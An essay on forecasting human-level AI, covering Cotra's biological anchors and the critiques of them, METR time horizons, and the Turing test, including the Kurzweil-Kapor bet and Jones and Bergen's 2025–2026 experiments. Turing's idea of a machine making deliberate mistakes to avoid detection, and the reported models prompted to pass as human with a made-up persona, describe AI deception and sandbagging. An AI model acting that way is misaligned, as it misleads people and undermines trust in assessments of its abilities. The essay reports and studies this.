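The lower end of McCarthy's range, five years, matters as much as the upper end, 500. Not knowing what the missing idea is gives no reason to think it is far away, though sceptics have often drawn that conclusion. Brooks said in 2017 that machines recognisably as intelligent and conscious as humans were well over 100 years off. McCarthy's argument supports neither that claim nor a prediction of 2029.

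McCarthy saw signs of missing ideas in what programs could and couldn't do. In 2007, they had some abilities that children don't normally develop until their teens but lacked others that two-year-olds have. They also played the board game Go very badly despite considerable effort to improve them, and he suspected that they lacked a way of dividing a position into parts, as people do. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by combining a large search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions. Its programmers had not supplied the method that McCarthy thought was missing. Somebody in 2007 could therefore have set "a program beats a top Go professional" as a threshold and kept it unchanged until a machine met it, although McCarthy's diagnosis would not have told them when or how that would happen.

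He was also confident that "more of the same" would not produce human-level AI. His examples in the same slides are a thousandfold increase in computer speed, more hand-written facts in a database and bigger neural nets. The systems behind the AGI claims of 2026 are very large neural networks, but his defenders can reply that these rely on methods invented after he wrote, and that those methods are the new ideas he asked for. The dispute is hard to settle because anyone who claims that fundamental ideas are missing also has to set a threshold for what counts as one, and he didn't say how new an idea must be.

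Paul Allen went further, arguing in a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he considered three ways to get the software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. He thought each was unlikely to succeed in time, partly because of a "complexity brake", in which progress gets harder as scientists learn more about the brain because each new level turns out to be more complicated. AI Impacts found too little support in the article to judge whether he was right, since he gave no measure of how fast research was moving or how far it had to go. Allen's prediction that knowledge would grow too slowly is also hard to reconcile with Popper's view that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

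Kurzweil replied to Allen in the same magazine with an argument about the genome that he had made in 2001 against the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In the 2001 version, he put the human genome at 800 million bytes, or 23 million without repetitions, which was less than Microsoft Word. He estimated that describing the brain's wiring would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. Most of the wiring must therefore come from growth and learning, and the initial design can't be endlessly complicated. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the brake keeps getting stronger, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to find. A file of 23 million bytes has 2^184,000,000 possible contents, so knowing the length of the right one does little to identify it.

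Kurzweil also thought that people close to a problem underestimate exponential progress. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish the rest in 15 years. If their output doubled every year, they would finish during the fourteenth year. This calculation works because the biochemists knew how long the genome was, but nobody knows what fraction of human-level software already exists. Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, which would have multiplied it by 28 between 2001 and 2030, but he had no way to show that this would be enough.

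Kurzweil did have a total to measure against for the brain itself, because he expected detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. Watts alone had modelled more than a dozen regions by 2001, and in 2009 Kurzweil estimated that researchers had modelled about 20. These counts are loose, but they look nothing like yearly doubling, and they suggest that Allen's doubts about understanding the brain were reasonable. Progress in AI came mainly from neural networks that learn from examples, as Kurzweil's 2024 book acknowledges. That approach is closest to building an equivalent from scratch, which Allen had also thought unlikely to succeed by 2045.

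### Landgrebe and Smith's claim of impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further than Allen in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), where they argue that machines can't reach human-level intelligence at all. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system. Its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, and averaging over time loses information about it.
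2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that reliably predicts how such a system behaves.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a predictive model of it.
4. Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

If they are right, the upper bound from emulation disappears as well, because no amount of computing would be enough.

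Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies that "nobody can" could mean either that nobody currently knows a method or that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger meaning and compare their claim to the halting problem, where mathematicians have proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. But they offer no such proof. Their evidence is about "known" and "existing" mathematics, and they cite the opinions of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg to dismiss the possibility of new mathematics. Rapaport remarks that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

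Rapaport also rejects the third step, because a program can produce the same results as a person without using the same internal process. Since people differ in ability, the program only has to get within the human range, and people manage with incomplete models of the world too. He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. I think the third step is the weakest because nobody has shown that a machine must do things the way the brain does, which is also why the conversion factor is so uncertain.

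Landgrebe and Smith also set a performance threshold. They hold that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport noted in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. Anyone who claims that machines will never reach human level must first specify what reaching it would involve. Landgrebe and Smith did so without knowing of any technology that could succeed, since they believed there was none.

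### Flight before aircraft

The conversion factor undermines computing thresholds, and the arguments from invention and missing ideas count against predicted dates for either kind of threshold. None of this prevents people from setting a performance threshold in advance. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin made a related point about building intelligent machines in 1977, quoted by Rapaport: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." People could also say what flight was long before anyone built an aircraft, because they had seen birds. They could ask for a machine that carried a person through the air from one place to another.

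A balloon met that description in 1783, more than a century before the first aeroplane. Someone who had been thinking of birds could fairly have objected that they meant something else. They would have had to add that the craft must be heavier than air and steerable, and they might not have thought of either condition until they saw a balloon.

Performance thresholds for intelligence can go wrong when the test, such as a bar exam, is meant to indicate wider abilities. McCarthy gives the example of repeating back a long string of digits. Children who do this well tend to have other intellectual abilities too, so the task is useful in an IQ test, but it is trivial for even an extremely limited computer. Chess turned out to be similar, because Deep Blue could use computation in place of a player's understanding. People who choose such a test assume that the machine will do the task roughly as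 a person does, and they can't check this until they know how the machine works.

Consciousness is a harder case, because no performance would show whether a machine is conscious. Any programmer can make a computer print "I am conscious". In his review of Kurzweil, Searle granted for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but still denied that this would make them conscious. He thought that to build a conscious machine, people would first have to find out how the brain produces consciousness. If he is right, a threshold that includes consciousness requires knowing the mechanism first. If the threshold covers only the ability to do a person's work, evaluators can test that work directly, though testing a whole job takes much longer than testing a string of digits.

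## How did a computing threshold fare once the technology seemed known?

By 2020, a forecaster setting a computing threshold could claim to know what technology would reach it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was behind most of the recent breakthroughs in AI, and networks improved fairly predictably as researchers gave them more computing. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, therefore asked how much computing it would take to train a powerful enough network with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford it.

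Cotra's answer ran to 169 pages and became the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. When she announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to spread the key graphs on social media.

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined as a trained model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't the same as human-level intelligence, although such a model would probably have to be about as capable as a person. Nobody can calculate the date of such a change directly, so she used a computing threshold instead. The threshold was the total computing needed to train the model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers).

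### Training a brain instead of running one

Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how fast a computer must be to run a human-level program. Cotra began with the same question, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. A middle value of 10^15 comes from about 10^15 connections, each carrying about one signal per second, with about one FLOP per signal. To convert from brain to computer, Cotra multiplied this by ten, because things people design tend to be less efficient than things that evolved. The result, 10^16 FLOP per second, matched Kurzweil's 2005 estimate.

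A supercomputer in Japan could already perform 10^17 FLOP per second, enough to run ten such brains. But a neural network can't do anything useful until it has been through training, which takes far more computing than running it afterwards. Cotra assumed that a brain-sized network would have about 10^15 parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had about 10^11. From the results of earlier training runs, she estimated:

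training computing = 10^30 FLOP × H

H is the "effective horizon" in seconds, roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. This takes a second for playing a slot machine and might take ten years for founding a company. Many tasks are harder to classify. Writing a good book would have a short horizon if it is mostly a matter of writing good sentences, but a long one if nobody can judge the writing until the book is finished. Even with H at one second, the Japanese supercomputer would need about 300,000 years.

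### Six guesses at the requirement

Cotra didn't know the right horizon, or whether to calculate the requirement this way at all, so she used six "biological anchors", each a different estimate of how much computing it took to produce a human mind. The medians below come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Cotra gave feedback on the summary.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
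| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | As much as one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% or 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% or 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
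| Evolution | As much as all animals did since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | | 10% |

(Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, and Alexander has them the other way round.)

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's computing speed by the length of childhood and youth. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, the total is 10^24 FLOP, only slightly more than it took to train GPT-3. Cotra thought this was far too low, because if so little computing were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI by accident. She raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

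For evolution, Alexander multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and by 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal, which gives 10^41 FLOP. He treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. The genome anchor uses the same roughly 800 million bytes that Kurzweil had cited as evidence that the brain's design is compact. Cotra's idea was that evolution had searched among short genomes that build large brains, and that researchers might do something similar. Alexander objects that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as long as ours, and that most of ours has little to do with intelligence.

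The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude. Choosing deep learning as the technology had not told Cotra how much of it would be enough.

### When somebody can pay for it

The threshold is crossed in the first year when the computing that some project can afford exceeds the computing that training requires. Cotra projected three trends to find that year:

- Better algorithms halve the computing required every two to three years.
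- The price of computing halves every two and a half years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- The largest budget for one training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

The table applies simplified versions of these trends to the medium-horizon anchor. It assumes that algorithms improve as fast as prices fall, that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and that 1% of the largest economy was about $200 billion that year and grows by 3% a year.

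| Year | FLOP required | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2035 | 4.7 × 10^32 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10^31 | 1.0 × 10^20 | $420 billion | 4.3 × 10^31 |

On these numbers, the threshold is crossed in about 2044. Cotra made this calculation for all the anchors, with a spread of possible values around each, then weighted and combined the results. She got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded 2052 to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision.

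Changing the assumptions seemed to move the result little. In 2022, Alexander changed the weights, cut the maximum budget to a tenth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress, and the middle date only moved to about 2065. Another critic, Matthew Barnett, argued that the price of computing had recently taken about three and a half years to halve. Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets* answers that Cotra had also run a conservative version with that rate and a lower limit on hardware improvement, and that it still gave a 50% chance by 2100. These exchanges were mostly about hardware and budgets, the parts she turned out to have forecast best.

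### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the calculation should be discarded. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote an imaginary dialogue in which he makes much the same case to Moravec, then to somebody who has added up the computing done by evolution, and finally to Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky thinks the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be plotted on a graph. The third is the conversion factor again, but it keeps falling as people learn more. To plot it, a forecaster would have to know how different methods turn computing into general intelligence, and anyone who knew that would be a long way towards building AGI. He compares Moravec's work on the retina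 to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where one can see.

Yudkowsky's most vivid argument compares computing power with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because machines and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He thinks they use computing just as differently, and that we find the computing comparison more convincing only because we know less about how brains and future machines compute.

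The comparison with electricity goes a little too far. Computing is at least closer to what a mind does, and in deep learning, more computing had reliably produced better results. Yudkowsky accepts that the current method could use more and more computing, but he doubts that this would keep improving the results. He guessed that an exact copy of GPT's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would perform about as well as a future GPT-4 "but not much better".

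In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy points out that Cotra's model already allows for better algorithms. Yudkowsky replies that the builders of AGI will take a different route from hers, not a more efficient version of it. If better algorithms only reduced the computing needed, he argues, older algorithms should do as well when given more computing. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, the methods of 2006 should have matched AlphaGo at Go with 8 to 16 times its computing. He thinks this is plainly false, because researchers in 2006 had no way to train networks like AlphaGo's.

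He also complains, less seriously, that forecasters always put AGI about thirty years away, as Cotra did in 2020. This observation goes back to the writer Charles Platt. It is a reason for suspicion, but it can't show which step of her calculation was wrong.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, had already explained in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he found the method useful even though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021), he answers Yudkowsky that the argument does not depend on deep learning being the technology that succeeds. He reasons that by the time somebody can afford the expensive route Cotra priced, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. Her date is therefore a soft upper bound, meaning AGI will probably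 arrive by then, and possibly much earlier.

This is a good answer to the objection that she needed to know the final design. If one method would work, the computing it needs is an upper limit on what is required, even if the final design uses another method. But Yudkowsky doubted that the method she used for her estimate would lead to human-level intelligence at any scale, while Karnofsky thought that something close to it probably would. Neither could prove his view in 2021.

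In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy asks Yudkowsky how he can call the estimate uninformative and also say that its date is too late. If the route works, the estimate is an informative upper bound. If it doesn't, AGI might need more computing than Cotra allowed, and her date could be too early. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this, but he treats the two claims as separate. He says that the estimate provides very little information and that he expects AGI sooner for other reasons.

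Karnofsky's reading also fits only part of what Cotra wrote. She agreed that the possibility of cheaper routes was a reason to think her dates too late, but she thought other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable data, were a reason to think them too early. On balance she recommended treating the result as "a rough central estimate". If AGI arrives in 2030, 2052 will have been correct as an upper bound, though not very useful, but more than twenty years too late as a central estimate.

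### What went wrong by 2026

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date from 2050 to 2040. In February 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that he thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. By then, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Alexander finds that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She missed that companies would also train each model for longer. Her large mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress. She forecast that it would make each unit of computing about 30% more effective per year, but the actual gain was about 200%. The figures come from John Crox's 2025 review of a successor to Cotra's model, and Crox took them from Epoch AI's data.

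A gain of 30% a year multiplies the value of computing by 1.3, and a gain of 200% multiplies it by 3. Over ten years the difference becomes enormous:

- 1.3^10 ≈ 14
- 3^10 ≈ 59,000

A model that needed 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods would need about 7 × 10^31 ten years later at the slower rate and 1.7 × 10^28 at the faster one. If nothing else in the medium-horizon example changes, the faster rate moves the crossing date from about 2044 to about 2032.

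Cotra's estimate came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computing later networks needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 68% a year, or 180-fold over ten years. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

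Her adjustment therefore accounts for a factor of only about 13 in the ten-year error, and the remaining factor of more than 300 comes from the measurement. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

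People arguing about Yudkowsky's essay had already met this problem in chess. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra, compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. With modern software, a team could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the computing. Hardware had improved more than a thousandfold, so software looks much less important by this measure. But no realistic amount of computing would have made the 1995 program play at the level of 2015, and by that standard software looks far more important. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the performance to be matched. A forecaster of AGI would want the rate for AGI itself, which nobody can measure before AGI exists.

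Some critics had warned about this part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the report in 2022, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also criticised her for giving trends like this a single value instead of a range. As a result, her probabilities looked cautious but left out much of the uncertainty, and she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the middle forecast of 2026.

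### Who was right about the method?

Alexander thinks the failure reflects fairly well on the method. The successor model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it, close to what many forecasters then expected. Alexander thinks Cotra chose the right quantities to measure but got one of them badly wrong.

Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that this vindicates Yudkowsky, who had said that nobody could forecast the growth of knowledge well enough to date AGI. The forecast went wrong on that point. One argument is that small random errors partly cancel. If a forecaster multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the answer is typically within a factor of about five. But if one guess is off by a factor of thousands, the other errors are too small to offset it. Averaging six anchors doesn't help either if the person choosing them has no reliable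 way to tell a relevant amount of computing from an irrelevant one. On this view, readers should have become suspicious of the other five anchors when they saw that one counted almost entirely the computation done by nematodes.

The critics also point out that in 2024 companies began training models to reason at length before answering, which uses more computing for each answer. They see this as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander mentions the same change but considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. Part of the disagreement is over how large a change Yudkowsky was predicting. He had said that even "a relatively small paradigm shift" would make the calculation useless.

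Yudkowsky correctly expected new knowledge to cut the computing requirement faster than Cotra allowed. He was less accurate about the form progress would take. As Alexander points out, researchers have been able to measure the improvement in methods since 2020 as a multiplier on computing. Deep learning also kept improving well beyond GPT-4, but companies had added new training methods by then, so his guess about an exact copy of GPT's design was never cleanly tested. His forecast is also harder to score than Cotra's because he declined to give a median year.

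Neither side can yet claim that the threshold itself was right. Alexander compares Cotra's date with newer forecasts, not with the arrival of transformative AI, and Crox's correction changes the estimated growth rate of computing without checking how much computing is enough. Only the lifetime anchor has been tested, and only partly. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and by Alexander's figures, computing adjusted for better algorithms has since grown 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, leading models would have passed the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP in about 2025, but no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution occurred that year. Cotra had given that anchor only 5% weight, so this is weak evidence about the others. At the same rate, models would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031.

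### From brains to trends

An early commenter on Cotra's draft suggested that readers keep her framework but substitute their own estimates of the computing required. Some later forecasters have stopped expressing the requirement as an amount of computing and instead use the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. These forecasters choose a horizon they consider sufficient and extend the trend to estimate when models will reach it.

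METR's horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's was the time needed to judge a change during training. Alexander treats the two as comparable when he argues that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so her short-horizon anchor has been ruled out. His conclusion doesn't follow, because a network might learn from feedback within seconds and still end up doing work that takes days, as in the example of a book written sentence by sentence.

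According to Alexander, models in February 2026 could handle tasks of several hours and were approaching a full day. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would begin to speed up its own development substantially once this horizon reached somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. Starting from an eight-hour day, it takes about four doublings to reach three working weeks and six to reach three working months. If horizons double every four months, those two thresholds would be reached only about eight months apart. By contrast, the lowest and highest of Cotra's anchors are more than forty doublings of computation apart.

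Measuring the trend this way doesn't require the brain's computing speed or the conversion factor, because the threshold is now one of performance. The forecaster still has to guess which horizon is long enough and assume that the trend will hold, even though it changed speed in 2024. A model that completes month-long tasks in METR's tests may fail at a month of real work, and Alexander warns that the horizon AI Futures has in mind could correspond to a very different number on METR's chart.

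## Can a conversation test serve as the threshold?

A conversation test is the oldest performance threshold for human-level machine intelligence, and Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 depends on it. Its advantage over a list of tasks is that nobody fixes the questions beforehand, so engineers can't train a machine on everything a suspicious person might ask in two hours.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator sends them typed questions to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. In the version most people now call the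 Turing test, the interrogator instead has to tell the machine from a human.

Typing keeps appearance and voice out of the game, and the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After half a minute his imaginary player answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't remark on the slip, but later in the paper he writes that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

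Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He expected the machine to need about 10^9 binary digits of storage. He thought the computers of 1950 were probably fast enough already, and that the main problem was programming. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, he estimated that about sixty people could write the program in fifty years if they threw nothing away.

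Many people have since treated Turing's prediction as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges. The game Turing first describes is harder, because the machine must mislead the interrogator as often as a man does. He also left out most of the rules a referee would need, such as how many games to play and how much the interrogators should know about machines, and he mentions the five-minute limit only in his prediction.

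Turing recognised that the game could be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he is slow at arithmetic, and a machine that thinks in its own way might likewise fail to pass as human. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine played well. The game could therefore provide evidence that a machine thinks, but little evidence that it doesn't.

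### The rules of the Kurzweil-Kapor bet

In 2002 Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager. Under the terms of Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

The two men spent months filling in what Turing had left open. Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, set out the resulting procedure:

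1. Each man, or someone he designates, sits on a committee, and the two members choose a third.
2. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", people unknown to the judges who compete with the computer.
3. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each. The three judges spend 24 hours on interviews, six of them with the computer.
4. Each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine, then ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

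To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The median of its three ranks must also be at least as high as the median ranks of two or more foils. These invented rankings show how the ranking condition works.

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
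| Foil 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The computer ties with Foils 2 and 3, so it meets the condition, even though Judge C thought it the least human of the four. If Judge B had put the computer below Foil 2, its ranks would have been 3, 1 and 1, and its median would have fallen to 1. Foil 2's median would have stayed at 2, so the computer would have failed.

Ranking guards against generous judges. An undecided judge can call all four candidates human under the rules, but must still put them in order. The rules guard less well against chance. A machine that judges couldn't tell from the foils would still fail some trials by chance, and the rules don't specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer must pass.

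The wording is not completely fixed either. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change a rule if they find it inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out, or contrary to "Alan Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine". If either man is unavailable, the committee decides. This clause lets them change the wording to protect the threshold's meaning. Turing stated the aim of determining human-level intelligence less directly, since he offered his game as a replacement for a vague question about thinking. The rules hadn't changed when Kurzweil reposted *A wager on the Turing test* in July 2020.

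### Why each man expected to win

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that to pass the test, a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. He doubted that a machine could do this, because people have bodies and are aware of themselves, and because emotion is at least as basic to them as reasoning. He also thought that most human experience isn't book learning, so a machine couldn't get it by reading.

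Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, found this last point the most compelling. He answered that machines would learn by interacting with people and by observing huge amounts of human interaction on the web. They would also have real or virtual bodies, and scientists would learn how emotion works by reverse-engineering the brain, which was also the basis for his 2029 date. He conceded that a machine would have to invent a human past, and that even people find a fictional history harder to defend than a real one. He therefore expected that a machine would have to be more intelligent than a human to pass.

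Long Now had announced no winner of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor by October 2026. Kurzweil or a committee member can call a session early by paying for it, and the rules provide for a final one in 2029. Forecasters favour Kurzweil. At the end of October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put his chance at 85% on Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which had 525 participants. The site's estimate for another question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029. In July 2025, traders in a much smaller Manifold market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, put his chance at 60%. That market pays out for Kurzweil only if Long Now declares him the winner, so its traders must also consider whether anyone will enter a suitable machine.

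### Eugene Goostman, 2014

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program had convinced 33% of its judges that it was human in five-minute conversations, just above the 30% in Turing's prediction. It posed as a 13-year-old boy whose first language was not English.

Kurzweil could have claimed victory but refused to. He objected that the boy's age and imperfect English in effect restricted the conversation, because judges would excuse ignorance and odd replies. He also thought five minutes made it easy to fool naive judges. When he tried the program himself, he asked how many marbles he would have if he added two to a bowl of two, and it replied that it had forgotten the number. It kept asking where he lived after he had told it. Kapor agreed with him. *How hard should the Turing test be? (2014)* records that Kapor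 answered "Not at all" when Long Now asked whether the result settled the bet.

Kurzweil had rejected earlier claims that the Turing test had been passed. When Jaron Lanier, referring to an annual contest, maintained that people had already "caused the Turing test to be passed", Kurzweil, who had once sat on the contest's prize committee, called this a misconception in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He also didn't expect a real pass to be recognized immediately. In *Passing the Turing Test*, he invents a news report in which scientists everywhere celebrate the achievement and a lifelong critic of AI admits defeat, then predicts that the real event will almost certainly get no such coverage. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected observers to debunk a series of early claims, and general agreement to come long after a machine had really passed.

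### Language models take the test

Large language models brought much stronger candidates. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. GPT-4 was judged to be human 54% of the time, and real people were judged to be human more often. A judge in this format can call every partner human, so the result shows only that people easily mistake the model for a person.

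Turing's arrangement makes the judge choose between a machine and a human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, used it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), which first appeared as a preprint in March 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

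The researchers wrote a short prompt that told a model to convince the interrogator it was human and gave it background such as recent news. They tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with this prompt and with a longer one that added the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 online workers, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine over the human.

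| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at identifying the human. All three models with the persona passed, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. ELIZA scored low, which shows that the interrogators weren't simply guessing.

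Even GPT-4.5 with the short prompt exceeded Turing's figure of 30%, scoring 36% across both groups, so his prediction came true about 25 years late. His storage figure was further off. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the 10^9 bits he predicted.

The study also weakens Kapor's argument about book learning. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models' training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind. Training on text was enough for the models to discuss such things convincingly for a few minutes.

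Neither version of the experiment comes close to the conditions of the bet. Fifteen minutes split between two witnesses leaves less than eight minutes for each, while Kurzweil and Kapor's rules allow two hours for each candidate. The interrogators were members of the public with no reward for being right, while the bet's committee can appoint experts. Jones and Bergen leave it to future work to try tests of an hour or more, expert judges and incentives.

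By a rough calculation, the machine in the bet would convince at least two of the three judges about 63% of the time if each judge independently had a 59% chance of taking it for a human, which was GPT-5's rate in the longer test. If two hours of questioning cut each judge's chance to 30%, the machine would convince at least two of them only about 22% of the time.

### Passing without general ability

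A test of human-level intelligence should give more capable machines higher scores, but this one often doesn't. With the short prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not score significantly higher than ELIZA, which can't do a school exercise. LLaMa-3.1-405B scored nearly as well as GPT-5, a later and much more capable model. The persona made more difference to the score than the choice between these two models.

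The interrogators' questions help to explain this. Turing had imagined interrogators asking about poetry, chess and sums, but these made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the witness's writing style to justify their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI, so it benefited from not behaving like a modern chatbot.

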